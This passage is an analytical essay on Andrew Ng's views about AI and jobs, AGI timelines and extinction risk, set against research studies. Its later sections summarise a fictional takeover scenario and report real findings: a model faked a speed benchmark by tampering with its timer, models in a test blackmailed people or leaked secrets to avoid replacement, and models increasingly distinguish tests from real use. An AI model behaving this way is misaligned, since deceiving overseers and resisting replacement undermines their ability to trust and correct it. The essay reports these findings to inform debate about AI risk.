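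Ng says the forecast failed both because reading X-rays proved harder than it looked and because it is only one of about 30 tasks that O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists for radiologists. He rates AI's potential as high for reading X-rays, medium for communicating results and low for dealing with complications, such as a patient who panics during a scan.

Counting tasks is a poor measure, though, because a rare emergency counts as much as image reading that takes all morning. Measuring time is better, and the result still supports Ng. *The Evolving Role of the Radiologist* (Dhanoa et al., 2013) followed radiologists in Vancouver and found that they spent about 36% of their time interpreting images, so even software that did this perfectly would not cover most of their working day.

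He then quotes Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, who says that AI won't replace radiologists, but radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't. Even if that is true, there could be far fewer radiologists. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) found that screening with AI support required 44% fewer readings by radiologists and detected at least as many cancers. Demand for scans kept growing, but if it had stayed fixed, a reduction like that could have eliminated jobs.

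Radiologists also have protections that copywriters and most other workers lack. Hospitals generally need a doctor to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis, and limits on training places keep radiologists scarce. Most telephone operators' jobs, by contrast, disappeared after automatic exchanges took over their main task. Radiology is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on a single task, but it is weak evidence of how many other occupations will fare as well, especially since Ng chose it after the forecast had failed.

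Ng claims that every wave of technology, from the steam engine to the computer, "created far more jobs than it destroyed". Haldane's history supports a weaker claim, that two centuries of machines have not reduced the share of people in Britain with jobs. About half the population is in work, much as in the early 19th century. The number of jobs has grown enormously, but so has the population.

The transition could also last longer than a working life. The share of British workers in unskilled jobs doubled between 1700 and 1850, as factories replaced craftsmen, and workers' share of national income fell in the early 19th century before it recovered. Haldane thought people had stayed ahead of machines by learning new skills, and that this might become harder once machines could do mental as well as manual work. Ng mentions the suffering of people whose jobs disappear and says they should have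 a safety net. But he expects them to be a "much smaller number" than those who need help adopting AI, and his only evidence is the historical pattern.

### Young workers and programmers

Some of the clearest signs of lost work have since come from Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind task analysis. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which he wrote with Chandar and Chen, uses ADP payroll records for millions of American workers. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Across all occupations, employment of people that age fell by 13% in the jobs most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed, after the researchers allowed for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate work rather than augment it,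 so Ng's distinction between the two is important.

Interest rates rose in the same years, and technology companies cut back after hiring too many people in the pandemic. Both could have contributed to the pattern, but it remained when the researchers left out technology firms, so these explanations are less likely to account for all of it.

Broader studies have found much smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. It ruled out average effects on pay or hours larger than 1% two years after ChatGPT came out. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was not changing much faster than in earlier periods of new technology.

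*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI since late 2022. It did find that young people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was barely statistically significant.

These findings can all be true, because a company that stops hiring beginners doesn't have to dismiss anyone, so its existing staff keep their pay and the effect on the whole workforce is small. Less hiring of beginners also follows from Ng's own feasibility test. If AI can do whatever a fresh graduate could do from written instructions, then fresh graduates are the first people an employer can do without. Ng worried that poor countries would lose the lower rungs of the ladder, but these may be disappearing from careers in rich countries too. Most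 of this evidence stops in 2025, though, and coding agents have improved a great deal since.

Ng remains optimistic about jobs. In the WSJ interview *Andrew Ng on AI's Potential Effect on the Labor Force*, he said "I don't want to pretend that there will be no job loss", but expected it to be less bad than people feared. He was more optimistic on the website of LearnVector, a teaching company he founded in 2026 with $100 million from Coursera: "Conventional wisdom says AI will replace people. I believe the opposite." In *A new AI company*, on the same site, he warns that students who rely on a chatbot do better on their homework but end up less skilled. The same could happen to a junior programmer who lets AI write all the code and never learns to check it.

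## What do the courses say about AGI and human extinction?

Ng re-recorded the opening lesson of "AI for Everyone" after ChatGPT came out, so comparing the transcripts of the 2019 edition (*AI for Everyone*) and the revised edition (*Quick Guide & Tips*) shows how much chatbots changed his mind about AGI.

| | 2019 edition | Revised edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards AGI | "almost no progress" | "tiny baby steps" |
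| Time still needed | "decades or hundreds of years or even thousands of years" | "decades, maybe even hundreds of years" |
| Fears of a robot takeover | "irrational" | "overblown and unnecessary" |

Ng no longer says AGI might be thousands of years away. He now says he hopes it will come in our lifetimes but isn't sure it will. He still advises people not to worry unduly, because he still thinks AGI is far away.

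### The Goldilocks rule

In Week 4 of the 2019 edition, Ng turns this advice into a rule, based on the Goldilocks story, that people should be neither too optimistic nor too pessimistic about AI. The pessimists he describes expect another "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding like those of past decades, but Ng says AI now creates too much economic value for that. The optimists believe superintelligence is coming soon and want to spend heavily on defences against "evil killer robots". Ng does not object to a few studies and some basic research, but he says much greater spending would go towards a danger that may be many decades or even hundreds of years away. He adds that fear of superintelligence distracts people from real problems.

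Ng calls people who fear extinction from AI optimists, which is an odd label. He means that they are optimistic about what the technology can do, which is a different question from whether the results will be good. Because he puts both on one scale, someone who thinks AI will become very capable and very dangerous looks overenthusiastic about it.

The middle position also depends on where the extremes are. In the same lesson, Ng says that an AI system with little data probably couldn't automate a call centre and reply flexibly to whatever customers write. That was a moderate opinion in 2019, but LLMs now write such replies routinely.

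### Three examples of AGI

The 2023 course, "Generative AI for Everyone", has a short lesson on AGI. Ng's slides give three examples of AGI: learning to drive a car with about 20 hours of practice, completing a PhD thesis after about five years of work, and doing all the tasks of a computer programmer or any other knowledge worker. A learner's notes on the course, *Generative AI for Everyone*, record Ng's warning that general-purpose AI is not AGI, which is a much higher standard.

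AI driving is still far from Ng's standard. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 100 million miles without a human driver by July 2025, but the software needed millions of miles on the road and billions in simulation to learn to drive. The comparison with a human learner is a little unfair, since a 17-year-old has already spent 17 years seeing and moving around.

AI is much closer to writing the thesis. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that AI had begun that year to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. Clark co-founded Anthropic and has an interest in the claim, but it is easy to check in mathematics, where models have proved conjectures that specialists had failed to settle for decades. A thesis in biology or history would be harder, because someone has to run the experiments or visit the archive.

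AI is also close to meeting the programming example. Coding agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, though a programmer also has to find out what customers want and stay responsible for a system for years. No AI system fully meets any of the three examples, but the lesson gave learners in 2023 little reason to expect that two of them would be this close by late 2026.

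Ng has since proposed a more practical standard, the Turing-AGI Test, in a New Year letter titled *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026). A judge designs several days of work for a test subject who has a computer, internet access and software such as Zoom. For example, the subject might train as a call centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. An AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. The judge reveals nothing about the work in advance, so developers can't tune their models to it as they can with a published benchmark.

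Ng complains in the letter that companies claim AGI is near by lowering the standard for what counts as AGI. But his own test is less demanding than his definition, because a system could pass it without being able to learn to drive. Even the test may be too demanding for judging danger, because a system that was very good at breaking into computers and at improving AI could do great harm while failing at call centre work.

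### When does Ng expect AGI?

Ng's forecast for AGI has changed little. In *AGI Progress Report*, a letter about the excitement over LLMs, he described the past year's progress as one year of what "might be a 50- or 100-year journey". In TIME's *Andrew Ng*, he said AGI would come someday but that this "feels quite far". He was confident that developers would not reach it just by scaling up transformers, the type of neural network behind LLMs. In February 2026 he still thought AGI was "many decades away", according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* (2026).

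Many people in the field expect it sooner. PYMNTS also cites a survey by AI Impacts and the universities of Oxford and Bonn, in which AI experts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. The researchers ran the survey in late 2023, before most of the progress in coding and mathematics, so a new one might well produce earlier dates. Elon Musk said in January 2026 that AGI would arrive that year. Clark now thinks we are in the early stages of the singularity, a period in which AI transforms the world faster than anyone can foresee. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) reported that Meta's chief AI officer called in November 2026 for the industry to fundamentally rethink how it develops advanced systems.

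Others in the AI industry share Ng's scepticism. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said there was a "0% chance" that AI would end the world by 2030, according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*. Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, doubts the idea of general intelligence. He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us because we can't think of the problems we are unable to grasp. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’* reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called this "plain incorrect". Their dispute barely affects Ng's definition of AGI, which requires only that AI match people, however specialised people are.

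Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but Ng's estimate of "many decades" now looks too confident. He may be right that scaling alone would not be enough, but developers have already added other methods, such as training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, so the limits of scaling are a weak reason to expect a long wait.

The reassurance in "AI for Everyone" depends entirely on its timeline. Even a correct timeline would not be quite enough, because the preparations might also take decades. In 2015 Ng compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem nobody could yet usefully work on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start on a solution. Ng's point about useful work was somewhat persuasive in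 2019, when researchers had few capable systems to study, but they have plenty now.

### Are the extinction scenarios too vague?

In "Concerns about AI", part of the 2023 course, Ng first lists harm that AI has already done, including fatal crashes of self-driving cars, unfair sentences in criminal cases, and the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading sent American share prices plunging. He then asks whether AI could cause human extinction and answers, "I don't see how."

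Ng tells learners that he sought out some of the smartest people he knows in AI who were concerned about human extinction. Some feared that a malicious person would use AI to make a bioweapon. Others feared that AI would wipe people out inadvertently, as people have wiped out many species without noticing. He found none of these arguments concrete, and says that most of them amount to "it could happen".

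That may have been true of his conversations, but more specific arguments were already in print. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had set out a six-step argument with a probability for each step. Since the course came out, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues have published *AI 2027* (2025), which describes a scenario almost month by month. In one of its two endings, a company uses AI to speed up its own AI research, and training rewards the models for looking honest, whether or not they are. The company sees warning signs but carries on for fear of losing to China. Governments hand over more and more of the economy and the armed forces to AI, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

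A detailed story isn't necessarily likely, since each added detail could turn out differently. Ng made a related point in a December 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, quoting the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on how vivid images lead people to overestimate the chance of a disaster. This makes it hard for people worried about extinction to persuade him, because he finds the danger too vague if they give no details and can attribute their fear to a vivid picture if they give many.

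People can also foresee a defeat without foreseeing how it will happen. An amateur can be sure of losing to a chess computer, for example, without being able to predict its winning moves. This is a fair answer to Ng's demand for details, but it works only if AI will be that much better than people at achieving its aims, and if those aims conflict with theirs.

Ng (2023) discusses bioweapons more fully in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* than he does in the course. He compared making a bioweapon to winning an Olympic medal. ChatGPT can tell you to find a good coach and train hard, but winning is still very difficult, as is the lab work needed to make a weapon. He also expected an early warning, because well-funded drug companies would be able to produce many new cures cheaply before a poorly funded terrorist group could produce a plague.

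The warning might not come early enough, because a new drug has to go through years of trials that a terrorist would skip. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

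### Can anyone prove a negative?

Ng tells learners that he can't prove superintelligence won't wipe out humanity, because that would be like proving a negative. In his Senate statement, he adds that he also can't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to come and destroy us.

Few people are asking for proof. Aircraft makers can't prove that a plane will never crash, so regulators ask them to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely unlikely, usually less than one in a billion flight hours. AI developers could try to meet a similar standard, though the numbers would be much rougher. The comparison with aliens is also weak, because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI and nobody is spending that much to bring aliens here.

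### Corporations, states and aircraft

Ng next argues that people have long controlled things far more powerful than any one person, such as corporations and nation states. But that control works through other people, since a company's staff can refuse an order or talk to a journalist, and a government needs soldiers who will obey it. An AI system that could do the work without people would remove those checks. The record with states is also mixed, since stopping Germany in the 1940s took a world war.

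Ng also compares AI to aircraft. Early planes killed many people, engineers learned from the crashes, and flying is now very safe even though nobody fully controls the wind or the pilot. He is right that a technology can be safe without perfect control. But engineers could learn from those crashes because they were still alive to study them. The same is true of the failures in Ng's own examples, which involve cars, share prices and prison sentences. Nobody could learn from an extinction, so all the lessons would have to come from smaller failures beforehand.

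Smaller failures may well come first, and they would help a great deal if AI systems behaved the same way in tests as in use, as aircraft do. But the *International AI Safety Report* found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

### Does AI protect people from other dangers?

Finally, Ng says that AI will be a key part of the response to climate change, pandemics and even an asteroid, and therefore improves humanity's chances of surviving the next thousand years. Counting the benefits as well as the risks is reasonable, but whether AI improves those chances overall depends almost entirely on how dangerous it is.

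In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet, 1 in 1,000 from climate change, 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic and 1 in 10 from AI. These are personal judgements, but on his numbers AI would add more risk than it removed, even if it eliminated the other three dangers completely. Anyone who thinks the risk from AI is close to zero will reach Ng's conclusion instead, so this is hardly an independent argument against the risk. Narrow tools that don't require AGI, such as models that design vaccines, would also provide some of the protection.

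### One in ten million

Learners hear no estimate of the risk in the course, but Ng gave the Senate forum one about five weeks after "Generative AI for Everyone" came out. He recommended listing the steps that lead to a catastrophe, estimating the chance of each and multiplying. For AI "taking over" and causing extinction within 100 years, he used three:

- A leading AI system goes rogue and picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
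- Other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1%.
- The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, such as access to nuclear weapons: less than 1%.

0.1% × 1% × 1% = 1 in 10 million

In *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Constantin (2026) reported the result of this calculation simply as Ng's odds. Ng had called the calculation hypothetical and admitted that some of its assumptions were debatable, but he also said he believed the risk was vanishingly small.

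The method is sensible, and Carlsmith had used it two years earlier. His six steps are that (1) powerful AI systems that make their own plans become feasible by 2070, (2) people have strong reasons to build them, (3) safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, (4) some systems seek power in damaging ways, (5) this permanently disempowers humanity, and (6) the result is an existential catastrophe.

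65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Permanent loss of power is a broader category than extinction, but that explains only a little of the 500,000-fold difference between 5% and 1 in 10 million.

Ng's second step, the chance that other systems would miss the danger, is the most doubtful. It has to be estimated on the assumption that one system has already gone rogue. If developers train their systems in similar ways, the flaw that corrupted that system may be in the others too. Changing his first step to 10% and his second to 50% makes the answer 1 in 2,000, which is 5,000 times higher. Those numbers are no better founded than his, but they show how unreliable "1 in 10 million" is. His estimate also covers only one route to extinction and leaves out terrorists with bioweapons.

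### How could a system get the wrong goal?

For the first step, Ng imagines an AI system that is asked to reduce carbon emissions and chooses to wipe out humans as the best way to do it. He thinks this is very unlikely because today's advanced systems have already learned that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm.

An AI model can identify what people want and still not do it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program faster, instead tampered with the timer that measured its speed. When METR asked the model afterwards whether the user had intended this, it answered no all ten times. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at fictional companies. Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed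 people or leaked secrets when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, and some noted in their reasoning that this was unethical. Direct instructions not to do this reduced the behaviour but did not stop it.

The researchers had designed that experiment to leave the models few good options, and a faked timer is far less serious than extinction. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control, though they were improving in relevant areas. Still, these results make 0.1% look far too low as the chance of a leading system going rogue over a century, even if most rogue goals would not involve killing anyone.

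The courses' lessons on AGI and human extinction don't explain how AI could cause extinction. In "AI for Everyone", Ng speaks of "evil clever robots" in the 2019 opening and "evil sentient robots" in the revised one, but a system can pursue the wrong goal without being evil or sentient if its training rewards something slightly different from what its developers want.

Ng had good material for explaining the fear that an AI system might pursue the wrong goal. In the 2019 edition he describes how his team taught a helicopter to fly upside down by rewarding it for doing so, and in the 2023 course he explains how RLHF trains a model towards high scores. He could have added that a system may learn to earn the reward without doing what its developers intended. In his Senate statement he describes a real case, in which YouTube tuned its recommendations to keep people watching and they ended up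 amplifying hateful content without most employees realising. Two minutes on that example would have made the fear much easier to understand.

### Ng on the people who worry

Ng has become blunter since he made the courses. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry was stoking fear for publicity and to shape regulation, as it had done before. He made a similar argument to the Senate forum in 2023, saying that large companies wanted burdensome rules that would keep new competitors out, though he accepted that some people who promote such fears are sincere.

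Some companies may well welcome rules that hurt smaller rivals. But Constantin found imitation rather than coordination in the wave of posts after the resignation. A company seeking good publicity would also be unlikely to choose an employee who accuses it of endangering everyone. The motive fits Hinton poorly too, since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.
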